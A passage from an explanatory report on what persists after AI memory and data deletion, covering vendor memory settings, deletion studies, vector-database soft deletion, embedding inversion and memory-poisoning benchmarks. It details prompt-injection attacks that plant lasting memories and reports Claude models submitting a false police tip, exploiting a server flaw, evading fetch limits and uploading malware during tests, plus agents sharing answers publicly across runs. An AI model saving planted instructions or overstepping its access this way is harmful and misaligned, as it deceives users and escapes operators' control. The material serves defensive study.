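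Employers have further controls, and their effects can change quickly. According to the August 2026 version of the same Anthropic help page, an owner who turned memory off for an organisation permanently deleted everyone's entries. By November, turning it off only stopped Claude from using them. Members can't see or delete the entries while memory is off, and Claude can use them again if the owner turns it back on. An administrator who learned the August rule could now wrongly believe that turning memory off deletes the entries.

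Some organisations also set a retention period that covers both chats and memory. For memory, the period runs from an entry's last update, so an entry that is updated repeatedly could outlast the chat it came from. Anthropic may still remove parts of the entry sooner.

### Temporary and incognito chats

Users can avoid some of this work by starting in a mode that writes no memory. ChatGPT's temporary chats don't create or update memories, but they can read existing ones unless the user chooses "Unpersonalized" before the first message. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* says the company may keep a copy for up to 30 days. Even an unpersonalized chat may use limited safety-related context from earlier conversations in rare, high-risk situations. If the user saves a temporary chat, it becomes a regular chat and can then add to memory.

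Claude's incognito chats neither read nor write memory. They do read the user's profile preferences and custom styles, according to Anthropic's *Use incognito chats*, so a researcher who uses them for independent test runs should clear those settings too. Anthropic keeps the chats for 30 days, or longer if an organisation's policy requires it, and on business plans the owners can export them. A user can instead turn memory off for a single ordinary chat. That chat writes nothing to memory but stays in the history, where Claude can find it if it searches past chats during a later one.

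With Gemini, a user can turn off the setting that keeps activity. Google still stores each conversation for up to 72 hours.

Claude's default settings would give the traveller some protection before she deletes anything. Claude does not save health topics unless the user opts in, so the treatment should not become a memory, though the trip to Lyon might.

### Asking an assistant to forget

Many people will ask the assistant to forget something instead of using the settings. Ohrimenko tried this in August 2026. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.6 Sol, was told to forget a fact and used it in the next exchange. With Microsoft 365 Copilot, the user also removed the fact from the list of saved memories. Copilot replied that it would not retain the information, but it referred to the fact in a later answer because the chat history still contained it. The vendors acknowledged Ohrimenko's reports.

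These are individual demonstrations, so they do not give a failure rate. They establish that a model's statement that it has forgotten something is no evidence of deletion, because deletion depends on the software around the model, not on the text it generates.

A request to forget a fact can make a model more likely to recall it, because the request usually repeats the fact. In one of Ohrimenko's laboratory tests, GPT-5 nano correctly answered 89% of questions about 40 facts before the user asked it to remove the facts, and 95% afterwards. Ohrimenko suggests that the requests had moved the facts closer to the questions in the prompt.

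### Deleting the copies

The memory code of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini is not public, so researchers measure deletion on published designs or systems they build themselves, where they can inspect every stored item and know which ones the model received. A vendor might keep records of which items were derived from others, or extra copies of the data, that the test systems lack. Outsiders therefore can't use the percentages from these experiments to work out how often a deleted fact survives in ChatGPT.

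Chen and colleagues tested the simplest problem, a summary that copies a secret from the original message. On 50 conversations they compared five ways of handling a deletion request:

- change nothing, as a control;
- remove the secret from the original text only;
- remove it there and write the affected summaries again from the cleaned text;
- remove it from both the originals and the summaries, dropping anything left empty;
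- replace it with a redaction marker in both.

When the system stored key facts, cleaning only the original text left about 21% of the codes recoverable with Gemma and 22% with GPT-4o-mini. The control for Gemma was also 21%, so the summaries had copied about a fifth of the codes, and deleting the originals removed none of those copies. The three methods that also treated the summaries left nothing that the researchers could recover.

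That result is weak evidence that deletion is easy once the system knows where the copies are, because the random codes were an easy target. A code such as "XQ7-VIOLET-3829" has no synonyms and implies no other facts, and the test counted only exact repetition. A summary that turned "I start treatment at the clinic on 12 March" into "has a medical appointment in spring" would have passed. The sample is also small. Even with no leaks in 50 independent cases, the true leak rate could plausibly be as high as 6%.

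### When later replies give the fact away

A model's replies can reveal a fact the user shared earlier by drawing on what follows from it. In Ohrimenko's main example, a user told Gemini to rely only on what the chat contained, then mentioned living in Paris. The user asked whether there was a river nearby, whether swimming was possible and which museums to visit. Gemini's replies named the Seine, the Louvre and the Musée d'Orsay.

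The user then deleted the four messages up to and including the last one that contained the word "Paris", and asked for a job application paragraph that included a preferred city. Gemini wrote that the user preferred Paris. The replies about swimming and museums were still in the chat and were enough for Gemini to infer the city. The conversation took place outside France, so Gemini is less likely to have taken the city from the user's location.

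Ohrimenko therefore defines deletion by what went into each reply. Let context(*m*′) be the set of messages that the model received when it wrote reply *m*′. The dependence set of a message *m* is then:

Dep(*m*) = {*m*} ∪ Dep(*m*′) for every reply *m*′ with *m* in context(*m*′)

The definition is recursive, so it includes replies that *m* contributed to only through other replies. Suppose a chat has eight messages, and the user wrote the odd-numbered ones. The system gave the model message 1 for replies 2, 4 and 8, but wrote reply 6 from message 5 alone. The dependence set of message 1 is then {1, 2, 4, 8}, and a correct deletion removes exactly those four messages.

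This rule is strict, because a message can be in the prompt without affecting the reply. It is also burdensome in an ordinary chat, where the model receives the whole conversation each time, so every later reply depends on message 1. Summaries extend this dependence across chats: if a profile draws on a hundred chats and goes into every prompt, each new reply depends on all hundred.

Ohrimenko's system, DeLLM, reduces the work by giving the model at most five earlier messages for each question, all similar enough to the question to be useful. It records them in a graph with an arrow from each message to the reply that used it. To delete a message, DeLLM follows the arrows from it and removes everything it reaches. The graph takes little space because it stores only a few message numbers per reply.

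Ohrimenko tested DeLLM on two sets of invented facts. One has 100 personas, each with ten statements, one of which the user later withdraws. The other covers fictional authors, with 40 facts to delete and 400 to keep. The comparison system stored the whole conversation and only received an instruction to remove the fact. The table gives the share of questions about the withdrawn facts that each system answered correctly.

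| Facts and model | Ordinary memory, before and after | DeLLM, before and after | No memory at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personas, GPT-4.1 nano | 100%, 96% | 100%, 2.5% | 1% |
| Personas, GPT-5 nano | 100%, 98.5% | 100%, 2.5% | 1.7% |
| Authors, GPT-4.1 nano | 75%, 70% | 95%, 27.5% | 32.5% |
| Authors, GPT-5 nano | 89%, 95% | 92.5%, 37.5% | 35% |

The last column shows how often a model gets the answer right by guessing. DeLLM came close to that level in every case, and it still answered all the questions about the persona facts the user wanted to keep. On 20 personas, deleting by similarity alone, with a threshold loose enough to match DeLLM's deletions, cut accuracy on the facts to keep from 100% to 25.8%.

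Smaller prompts can lower accuracy. On 100 conversations from another benchmark, DeLLM answered 79% of questions correctly with GPT-4.1 nano and 69% with GPT-5 nano, compared with 84% and 76% for models that received everything. DeLLM did better than those models on the longer author data.

The tests made it easy for DeLLM to find what to delete, because each request pointed to the statement the user wanted removed. For summaries, Ohrimenko proposes recording their sources and rewriting them when a source is deleted, but the experiments did not include this. DeLLM may also mark messages as unavailable and leave them on disk. That would keep them out of later answers but would not protect them from anyone who can read the database.

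### Evidence the user supplied separately

A dependence set covers only what the model wrote. If the user also said "I usually run next to river Seine", that message stays because the model didn't write it. Ohrimenko acknowledges this gap, and Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark around it in *MEMCUT*.

They designed 456 secrets and hid them in 15 conversations averaging 2,893 messages each. Each secret appears explicitly in at least one message. About eight other messages contain clues to it, but none is enough to reveal it alone. For example, someone might infer the traveller's treatment from a hotel search, a request for sick leave and a question about eating before an anaesthetic.

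Several combinations of messages can be enough to work out the same secret. Write *D* for the messages that state it, and call a minimal combination that implies it a sufficient set *S*. Deleting a set of messages *X* removes the secret if:

*D* ⊆ *X*, and *X* ∩ *S* ≠ ∅ for every sufficient set *S*

A typical secret has about 16 sufficient sets. Because these sets overlap, breaking all of them requires deleting an average of three well-chosen messages, and never more than five.

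Zhang and colleagues tested five memory designs with four models. Two store every message word for word. The other three are published systems: MemoryBank adds daily summaries to the raw messages, Nemori rewrites stretches of conversation as narratives, and LightMem keeps consolidated summaries without the original text. After each deletion, the researchers asked a multiple-choice question about the secret in two ways. For native recovery, the system had to find the relevant memories itself. For residual recovery, they gave the model every surviving item that came from the disclosure or the supporting messages.

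| What the system deleted | Native recovery | Residual recovery |
|---|---|---|
| The disclosure and everything made from it | 17–77% | 85–99% |
| Also the ten messages most similar to the request | 10–44% | 48–86% |
| Also ten messages that a model chose from the twenty most similar | 4–33% | 39–76% |

An assistant that can no longer answer may therefore still hold everything needed to work out the secret. Residual recovery is an easy test, though, because the researchers had already picked out about eight relevant messages from thousands. It indicates what a determined reader of the store could establish, but gives little indication of what the assistant would mention unprompted. Zhang and colleagues also wrote the conversations to include clues to each secret, so it is unclear how often real conversations contain such clues.

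The model-guided clean-up failed mostly because its twenty candidates contained only about half of a secret's supporting messages. On a subset of 144 secrets, deleting all twenty still left 43% to 72% recoverable. Letting the model choose its ten deletions from sixty candidates instead of twenty lowered residual recovery by 12.5 to 23.9 percentage points. Summaries were not the main cause, since residual recovery after the clean-up was still 41% to 46% in the store that kept single messages word for word and derived nothing from them, much like LightMem's 39% to 43%.

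Secrets that link several people or firms were the hardest to remove. In one case, a user wanted the assistant to forget that their company had hired a firm owned by the chief financial officer's wife. The secret depends on four links: the hiring, the firm's ownership, the marriage and the officer's identity. Two messages support each link, and deleting both messages for any one link would have been enough. From the first twenty candidate messages, the model deleted two of these eight, but they belonged to different links, so every link still had one message left. It deleted both messages about the marriage only when it had fifty candidates.

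Searching more widely also risks deleting things the user wanted to keep. In tests with two of the models across the three memory systems, about 64% of the messages that the model-guided clean-up selected were unrelated to the secret. When a system has merged several messages into one narrative, removing any of them removes the whole narrative. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how much useful memory this lost.

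## What remains in search indexes, databases and backups?

Many databases delete a record by marking it as deleted and skipping it in later searches, so an item in an assistant's memory may remain on disk after the assistant has lost access to it. The index an assistant uses to search documents may keep deleted items in the same way, and backups may hold older copies of both. Some of this data can still appear in answers to ordinary questions, while the rest can be found only by someone who can read the files.

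### How an assistant finds a document

Suppose the traveller uploads a letter from her clinic. The app cuts it into chunks, passages short enough that several fit into one prompt, and stores an embedding of each. When she asks a question, the app ranks the chunks by how closely their vectors match the direction of the question's:

sim(*q*, *v*) = *q* · *v* / (‖*q*‖ ‖*v*‖)

Here *q* is the question's vector and *v* a chunk's. Developers call this way of finding text for a prompt retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

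Comparing the question with millions of stored vectors is slow, so most vector databases use an approximate index, usually a hierarchical navigable small world (HNSW) graph. Each vector is a node linked to some of its near neighbours. The bottom layer contains every node, and each higher layer contains a smaller sample. A search starts at the top layer, moves repeatedly to the neighbour closest to the question, and drops down a layer when no neighbour is closer than the current node. The number of steps grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of vectors.

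These links complicate deletion because searches for other vectors pass through the node being deleted. Removing it can cut their routes unless the database reconnects its neighbours or rebuilds the graph. Rebuilding puts a heavy load on a busy server. In a test by Qdrant, which makes a vector database, the median search took 780 milliseconds while the server was building its graph and 4.3 milliseconds once the graph was complete.

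Databases therefore tend to use soft deletion, which means marking the vector as deleted, filtering it out of results and cleaning it up later. The practice is older than vector search. Elastic's *Lucene's Handling of Deleted Documents* describes it in Lucene, a widely used text search library whose index files take too much work to update for every deletion. The marker is often called a tombstone. RavenDB's *Tombstones* explains that it is also needed to pass the deletion on to indexes and to copies of the database on other machines, since the document itself is gone. Ding and colleagues describe forgetting in agent memory as changing what is retrieved without erasing the underlying data.

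### Reading deleted vectors from the files

Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost Vectors*, tested what soft deletion leaves behind. They stored 5,000 Wikipedia passages in ChromaDB, an open-source vector database, and deleted 500 with the normal command. ChromaDB correctly returned nothing for the deleted items, but its directory stayed the same size. When the researchers opened the index file with hnswlib, the library ChromaDB uses for its graph, they recovered all 500 vectors, practically identical to the originals.

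Their evidence on two other systems is weaker. FAISS, a vector search library, has no delete function for the type of HNSW index they used. An application has to hide unwanted vectors itself, so the researchers unsurprisingly found them still in the index. They could not read the file format of Weaviate, another vector database. Its files grew from 52.5 to 55.4 MB after the deletion, which is consistent with marking vectors as deleted but doesn't show how long the vectors stayed.

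Reading these files requires access to the disk or a copy of it, for example through a dishonest administrator, a badly configured cloud folder or a stolen backup. Nobody could do it by chatting with the assistant.

### Turning a vector back into text

A list of 768 numbers looks harmless, but researchers had shown by 2020 that embeddings reveal information about the text behind them. Later methods, known as embedding inversion, try to reconstruct the text itself. Chakraborttii and colleagues used one called Vec2Text, which starts with a guess and repeatedly corrects it:

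*x*ₖ₊₁ = *C*(*e*, *x*ₖ, *φ*(*x*ₖ))

Here *e* is the stolen vector, *x*ₖ is the current guess, *φ* is the embedding model, and *C* is a second model trained to rewrite a guess so that its embedding moves closer to *e*. A single correction took 30.7 milliseconds per record and achieved 98.4% of the method's final quality. At that speed, one GPU could process a million vectors in under nine hours.

| Deleted records | What the researchers recovered |
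|---|---|
| 98 Wikipedia biographies of living people | 46.4% of places, 25.5% of people's names, 6.2% of organisations |
| 1,000 invented patient records | 73.4% of genders, 65.0% of first names, 49.9% of surnames, 28.0% of diagnoses, 3.4% of drugs, no birth dates or record numbers |
| 1,000 simulated health histories | All ages and genders |
| 100 real intensive-care notes | Almost nothing |

Most of the wording was wrong even where names came through. The researchers measured overlap with ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 based on the longest run of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. The Wikipedia passages scored 0.207, which is a loose paraphrase at best but well above chance. When the researchers added so much noise that the vectors kept no measurable similarity to the originals, the output scored about 0.073.

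Two checks suggest that the names did not match by chance. Vec2Text produced a person's name for 42% of 200 random vectors, but none of those names matched a real surname in the test data. The researchers also picked 50 deleted Wikipedia records whose names and places appeared nowhere in the remaining data, and recovered at least one name or place from 9 of them.

The results depend heavily on how well the attacker's tools match the data. For the real intensive-care notes, ROUGE-L was about 0.005. Further training on medical text and a wider search raised it to 0.232 on the notes the researchers retained, so the first low score did not show that the notes were safe. With embeddings from an OpenAI model, the score was only 0.020. The paper still concludes that an attacker need not know the victim's embedding model. Its evidence is a test that used other models to evaluate text Vec2Text had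 already reconstructed from the matching model's vectors, so it does not show whether an attacker could reconstruct the text without knowing the model.

Deleted images were easier to identify. Given the vector of a deleted photograph, a simple classifier identified the right person out of 158 in 99% of cases. It had other labelled photographs of the same people for comparison, so the result applies to recognising someone already on file.

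The paper also reports zero recovery after "hard deletion", but the researchers simulated deletion by encrypting the vectors and discarding the key. The result therefore applies to encryption, which a later section discusses as a remedy.

### Can a hidden vector affect other searches?

Soft deletion marks vectors as deleted but leaves them in the graph, so searches may still pass through them. Chakraborttii and colleagues measured this on a FAISS index of 1,000 vectors, with 50 chosen for deletion. Before deletion, a query needed 672.7 distance calculations on average and took 34.8 microseconds. Soft deletion changed neither number. After true deletion, the figures were 669.9 calculations and 33.3 microseconds.

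The researchers suggest that an attacker could use the 4.3% time difference to work out which kind of deletion a service had performed. That is right in principle, but a difference of 1.5 microseconds would be very hard to detect over a network.

They also found that 95% of the result lists differed between soft and true deletion. The queries were all tiny variations on the deleted vectors, where any difference should be largest, so the experiment does not show how often a soft-deleted letter would still influence what other people find in an ordinary search. A researcher who needs independent test runs can avoid the problem by building a new index from the same documents for each run.

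### When the database finally removes the data

Vendors document very different clean-up schedules. The table draws on Qdrant's *Optimizer*, Weaviate's *Vector index*, the deletion policy of the hosted database Pinecone, and Zilliz's *Set Collection TTL*, which covers items with an expiry date in a managed version of the database Milvus. The FAISS entry is an inference from the fact that FAISS has no delete function.

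| System | At deletion or expiry | Physical removal |
|---|---|---|
| FAISS (the HNSW index above) | The application must hide the vector | When the operator builds a new index |
| Qdrant | Marks the vector | When it next rebuilds that segment of the data |
| Weaviate | Adds a tombstone | Index clean-up every 5 minutes by default; disk space later |
| Zilliz | Drops the item from results | At the next compaction, due within 24 hours |
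| Pinecone | Marks the data and blocks access | Within 90 days |

(Compaction here means rewriting storage files without the deleted records. It has nothing to do with summarising a conversation.)

Only some of these are deadlines. With the values given in its documentation, Qdrant cleans up a segment when it has at least 1,000 vectors and more than 20% of them are marked as deleted. If the traveller's letter accounts for five vectors in a segment of 10,000, deleting it marks only those five, and clean-up requires more than 2,000. Qdrant also drops marked vectors whenever it rebuilds a segment for another reason, but that could take a long time in a collection that rarely changes.

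Weaviate's five-minute cleanup interval applies to the graph, and very large indexes may need several rounds. In *Storage Size Not Reducing After Deleting Content Chunks in Weaviate*, a question on the company's forum, EVAi_Developer-1 had been deleting all the data of departing users and found that the reported number of objects did not fall. A reply explains that disk space is freed only after compaction has run several times.

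Different parts of one database can also have different cleanup schedules. DataStax's *Deletes and tombstones* warns that the command for compacting a table clears tombstones from the table but not from its indexes, which need a separate command.

An empty search result does not prove that data has been removed. Mixpeek, which sells a search platform, described a case in its own service that it fixed in August 2026. If the clean-up of a deleted collection failed, the system kept a tombstone, or deletion marker, so it could retry. Requests to read or list the collection correctly returned nothing, while data was still waiting to be removed.

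### Free pages, histories and backups

Ordinary databases also leave deleted data behind. SQLite, a small database that many applications use, normally keeps a deleted row's bytes in its file until new data overwrites them. Chakraborttii and colleagues point out that even a deleted encryption key can survive on the file's free pages. Text can survive there too, so if an app stored the clinic letter's chunks in SQLite next to their vectors, an intruder might still read the deleted letter directly, without embedding inversion.

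Some databases keep old versions on purpose. PingCAP's *Data Purge and Recycle* describes a "time travel" feature in TiDB Cloud Lake that lets customers look up earlier states of their data. Deleted rows stay available until a clean-up command, `VACUUM`, removes them. Until then, the traveller's assistant would no longer find her chat, but an employee with the right database access could retrieve it with a query.

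Other copies remain until their retention period ends. The Actian Data Platform removes deleted data from cloud storage after at least 35 days by default, according to Actian's *Data Storage and Retention*. The design-software company Altium publishes a typical backup schedule in *When I delete data from the workspace* (2026). It keeps daily copies for 7 days, weekly ones for a month and monthly ones for six months. If a service on that schedule made a monthly backup the night before the traveller deleted her chat, the chat would remain in that backup for about six months.

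A backup contains the vector index as well as the text, and Chakraborttii and colleagues reconstructed passages just as well from a backup copy as from the live file. Cleaning the live index does not change copies made earlier. An operator who restores last month's backup after a crash also restores everything users have deleted since, and ordinary questions can retrieve it again unless the operator has kept a list of those deletions and reapplies them.

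### When a search copy outlives access rights

A search index holds a copy of documents stored elsewhere, and that copy can become out of date. Microsoft's *Foundry IQ SharePoint (indexed) knowledge source is now generally available* (2026) describes an index over company documents in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system. The index stores each document's access permissions with its chunks and returns only chunks that the person asking is allowed to see. But it records those permissions at indexing time, so a change to one document's permissions takes effect only after the next successful synchronisation. A change that a document inherits from its parent folder may need an explicit resync. Until then, a contractor who has lost access to a folder could still receive its contents in an answer.

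The best-known public case involved Microsoft's assistant Copilot and GitHub, a site where developers store code in projects called repositories. *Wayback Copilot* (2025), by the security company Lasso, reports that Copilot could return the contents of one of Lasso's private repositories. Lasso had briefly made the repository public by mistake, and Microsoft's search engine Bing had saved a copy. By then, GitHub showed outsiders an error page for the repository. ChatGPT, which also used Bing, could sometimes confirm that the repository existed but did not return its contents.

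Lasso then listed repositories that organisations had made public at some point in 2024, checked which ones were no longer public, and searched Bing's cache for them. It extracted data, including more than 300 passwords, keys and access tokens, from 20,580 repositories belonging to 16,290 organisations. These totals count what was in Bing's cache. Lasso demonstrated retrieval through Copilot on individual examples, so Copilot might not have returned data from every repository.

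Lasso told Microsoft about the problem in November 2024. According to TechCrunch's *Thousands of exposed GitHub repositories, now private, can still be accessed* (2025), Microsoft rated it "low severity" and called the caching behaviour acceptable, but stopped linking to cached pages in Bing's results that December. It also closed the public address where people could read them. On 14 January 2025, Lasso asked Copilot about a repository that was no longer on GitHub and obtained the code, because Copilot could still read cached pages that people could no longer open.

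It is unclear what has happened to the cached copies since then. In July 2026 the AI Incident Database's *Microsoft Copilot Reportedly Able to Access Cached Data from Since-Private GitHub Repositories* still listed only partial mitigations, and there seems to be no public confirmation of a full purge. Site owners can use Microsoft's content removal tool to ask Bing to refresh an outdated page, but they have to know about the copy and submit each page separately. Lasso advised the affected companies to revoke any exposed keys, which makes the remaining copies of those keys useless, but an exposed medical letter cannot be revoked in this way.

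## Can planted instructions or an agent's own actions outlast a reset?

Outsiders can plant lasting state in an assistant without access to any of its databases by getting the assistant to save it. An agent can also change things outside the provider's systems, where the provider can't delete them. Starting a new conversation doesn't remove the planted state or undo the agent's changes.

### From a web page to a memory

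Prompt injection is text from an outside source, such as a web page or an email, that a model treats as an instruction. It works because the model receives the operator's rules, the user's request and the outside text as one sequence of tokens, and has no reliable way to tell instructions from other content. An ordinary injection stops working once its text leaves the prompt, but a memory feature can make it last.

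Suppose the traveller asks her assistant to compare hotels in Lyon, and one hotel's page contains hidden text meant to make the assistant remember that she always books with the hotel's chain. If the assistant saves this as a preference, it may affect her next trip too. Security researchers call this memory poisoning. Microsoft found "Summarize with AI" buttons designed to do the same thing, but the user had to click them.

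Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, studied the attack in stages. The assistant reads a document that contains the planted text, and then three things must happen:

written: *m* ∈ *W*(*U*, *M*)
retrieved: *m* ∈ *R*(*U*′, *M*′)
used: the answer to *U*′ follows *m*

Here *m* is the memory the attacker wants, *U* is the request with the document attached, and *U*′ is a request in a later session. *M* and *M*′ are the stored memories before and after the first session, *W* is the process that writes them, and *R* is the process that selects some for a new prompt. The overall success rate is a product:

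P(success) = P(written) × P(retrieved, if written) × P(used, if retrieved)

The attacker only has to supply the document. They cannot see the user's memory and are absent from the later session.

### Why ending the session does not help

When the chat ends, the hotel's page is no longer in the prompt, but the note remains and looks like any other preference. Nothing in a later chat shows the traveller why the assistant keeps suggesting one chain. Deleting the old chat can make the cause harder to find. With Claude, for example, this would usually remove the record of the hotel's page but keep the note. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) write in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that current agents have no robust way to track where a stored memory came from.

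The planted note may not be saved until after the session, because some memory systems, such as Mem0, use a separate process to read conversations and save facts from them. If an operator clears the memory before that process finishes, the note could appear afterwards, much as a delayed write can refill vLLM's external cache after a reset.

### How often planted memories work

Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated search to find wording that would work with many documents and many goals. They tested it on 700 document-goal pairs, using documents such as news articles, legal filings and code. In 500 pairs, the planted memory was meant to change how the assistant behaved in conversation, and in the other 200, what an agent did.

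The table shows how many planted memories were saved in tests of six leading models from spring 2026. The model wrote its own memories in half the tests. In the other half, a separate memory manager watched the conversation and wrote them.

| Model | Conversation goals, model writes | Conversation goals, manager writes | Agent goals, model writes | Agent goals, manager writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
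| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 80.4% | 97.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 75.0% | 91.5% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 13.6% | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 54.2% | 67.0% | 59.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78.8% | 81.0% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 86.4% | 88.5% | 82.5% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant and explicitly refused to save the memory more often than the other models. The surrounding software also mattered, as GPT-5.5 saved fewer planted memories when the researchers presented documents and memory tools in the style of Claude or Gemini.

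The quality of the attack also mattered. An older method, which hides the instruction in a fake user review, worked at most 4.2% of the time on conversation goals when the GPT models and Claude wrote their own memories, but 62.4% to 79.0% of the time with the other three models.

To test the later stages, the researchers mixed planted memories with harmless ones and opened new sessions without the original document. When the new request was on a related topic, the memory manager retrieved the planted memory 90% to 98% of the time. The models then acted on it in 42% to 85% of conversations and 60% to 89% of agent tasks. For unrelated requests, retrieval fell to 3–18% and use to 0–17%. Some systems, including ChatGPT as the paper describes it, put every stored memory into each prompt, so the retrieval stage offers no protection in those systems.

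Across all three stages, the attack succeeded in 41.0% to 73.9% of conversations on a related topic and 3.0% to 66.0% of related agent tasks. On unrelated topics, it succeeded in at most 1% of conversations and 5% of agent tasks. A planted memory can therefore have no visible effect for months, until the user raises a related topic, so a few normal chats after a clean-up are weak evidence that the memory is gone. The experiment did not measure how often real users would raise such a topic, though an attacker could choose a common one, such as shopping.

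The researchers also tried 25 attacks on each of three live products. ChatGPT and Claude each saved 24 of the planted memories, and Kimi saved 22. Because the researchers chose attacks that had already worked, the results confirm that the problem exists in real products but don't show how common it is there.

### Memory designs that resist better

Dash and colleagues compared two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. They distinguish four ways an entry gets into memory. The agent may follow an explicit instruction to save something, or a standing rule to save whatever seems relevant. It may also save a summary during compaction, or turn a finished task into a skill, a written procedure it can reuse.

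The benchmark has 3,240 test cases. In the table, "saved" is the share of attacks that put the false entry into memory, and "used" is the share of those entries that changed the agent's behaviour in a later session.

| Type of attack | OpenClaw: saved, used | HERMES: saved, used |
|---|---|---|
| Direct instruction | 18.3%, 44.2% | 42.7%, 86.3% |
| Instruction with a delayed trigger | 67.9%, 13.8% | 76.0%, 92.8% |
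| Repeated claim that survives compaction | 45.1%, 11.3% | 85.2%, 69.9% |
| Plausible false fact | 8.3%, 5.9% | 64.5%, 42.1% |
| Invented record of a past success | 31.7%, 11.7% | 73.3%, 35.5% |
| Harmful step in a skill | Not applicable | 58.3%, 61.7% |

Multiplying the two rates for each type and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES. Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to two design choices. HERMES saves information more readily, partly because it compacts its memory after only 2,200 characters. It also copies its memory into the prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw reads memory only when the agent calls a search tool.

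The comparison supports saving less and retrieving only on request, but it covers two agents and one model. The agents also differ in more than one way, so it can't separate the effect of each choice. In some domains, including email and web browsing, the researchers put the attack into the prompt as labelled outside data instead of letting the agent fetch it, so rates in real use may differ.

A HERMES session works from a copy of the store made when the session began, so deleting a planted entry from the store would presumably not remove it from sessions that are already open. The operator would have to end those sessions too.

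Skills may be even harder to repair. HERMES revises a skill after using it and treats every step that ran without an error as sound. Later revisions can build on a harmful step, so removing that step alone could break the skill.

### When the agent makes more copies

An agent that follows a planted instruction may record what it did, and that record can carry the instruction into later sessions. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that tracks this. It adds the planted text to a single tool result, then lets the agent continue with ordinary office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. The benchmark has 155 task sequences of up to 60 sessions. In 31 of these sequences, the agent's memory already holds an average of 48 earlier conversations, which tests whether the planted entry gets lost among harmless ones.

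All five memory systems tested were vulnerable, though the effects varied substantially. When a second model refined the planted text for each memory system, attack success rose by roughly 2% to 31%.

Yang and colleagues distinguish persistence, in which the system retrieves the entry that first stored a planted instruction, from propagation, in which it retrieves a later entry that also contains the instruction. Suppose a malicious email leads an agent to save a false preference for forwarding invoices to an outside address. Each time the agent forwards an invoice, it may save a record of doing so. A user who deletes the original preference could leave those records in place, and they might lead the agent to start forwarding invoices again.

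The benchmark excludes retrieved memories from the material it gives each system to save. A product that saved whole prompts would probably make more copies, since it would save the instruction again with every retrieval. To remove every copy, the operator needs lineage that also covers records of the agent's own actions.

### Defences before the memory is saved

Warnings in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) work well with some models and barely at all with others. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, a simple warning against saving memories from outside documents cut the share of conversation goals that Gemini 3.1 Pro saved from 88.6% to zero, but GPT-5.4 still saved 96.8%.

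With a warning refined by an automated search, all six models saved 6.2% or less of the planted memories. But when the researchers adapted the attack to that warning, Kimi K2.6 saved 64.6% and DeepSeek V4 Pro saved more than a fifth. Combining the simple warning with markers around outside text held Kimi to 3.0% against an adapted attack, but DeepSeek still saved 56.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro saved almost none under either defence. Operators therefore have to test a warning on the model they use, and again after changing models.

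Another approach is to filter documents before the assistant reads them. Dash and colleagues tested four existing filters for prompt injection. The best, PromptArmor, caught 67.7% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless inputs. It caught 84.4% of attacks that contained recognisable signs of an instruction, but only 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary information. Retraining another filter, PIGuard, on memory attacks raised its detection rate from 38.3% to only 47.7%, and its false alarm rate rose from 0.3% to 5.3%.

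A false statement about a company's Wi-Fi rules can look exactly like a true one, so a filter that checks only the text has little basis for telling them apart. Dash and colleagues instead recommend that, when saving an entry, the system record where it came from, limit what outside documents can add, and compare the entry with what the agent has permission to do. They did not test these measures.

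### Actions outside the provider's systems

An agent with tools can leave state in places that no memory setting covers. If it copies a planted instruction into a project's files or code repository, the next agent to work on that project may read it. A job scheduled for every Monday will keep running even if the user deletes the chat that created it. The operator can remove the file and cancel the job if it knows about them and controls the systems they are on. Removing a sent email, a submitted form or a post on somebody else's website depends on other people.

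A case from Philadelphia shows how little an internal reset can do about actions an agent has already taken. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a police site that collects tips about unsolved murders, and the model submitted a form there indicating that it might have information about a case.

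The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. Destroying the test's container and every transcript would not have removed the tip from those records, and it would have made it harder to establish where the tip came from.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups such cases into four kinds. Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites, used a software flaw to run commands on a server, accessed data that a site had restricted to token holders or people who paid a fee, and got around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic notified the government agencies involved and describes the real-world impact as minimal.

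In more serious cases, Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One model uploaded malware that ran on 15 systems before somebody removed it, according to Android Authority's *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (2026). Deleting the test environment would not have removed the malware from those systems.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Claude was told during the tests that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anyone who believed the tests were offline would have thought wiping the container was a complete reset.

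These effects also took a long time to find. Anthropic identified three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but it had missed some transcripts from tests with internet access. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, in those missed transcripts. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that the first pass flagged, and found no further cases of similar or greater severity. Anthropic could not have done these searches if it had deleted each transcript when its test ended.

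### Traces between test runs

Besides the public pages that some websites create from search queries, posts that agents leave online can also reach later test runs. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and shared answers on the public internet during a web research task, leaving about 18,000 posts. More generally, if someone feeds a model's outputs back to it, those outputs can carry information between calls that look independent.

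Answers passed between runs raise the average score and also make it less certain than it appears. Suppose each of *n* runs succeeds with probability *p*, and the results of any two runs have correlation *ρ*. The variance of the average is then:

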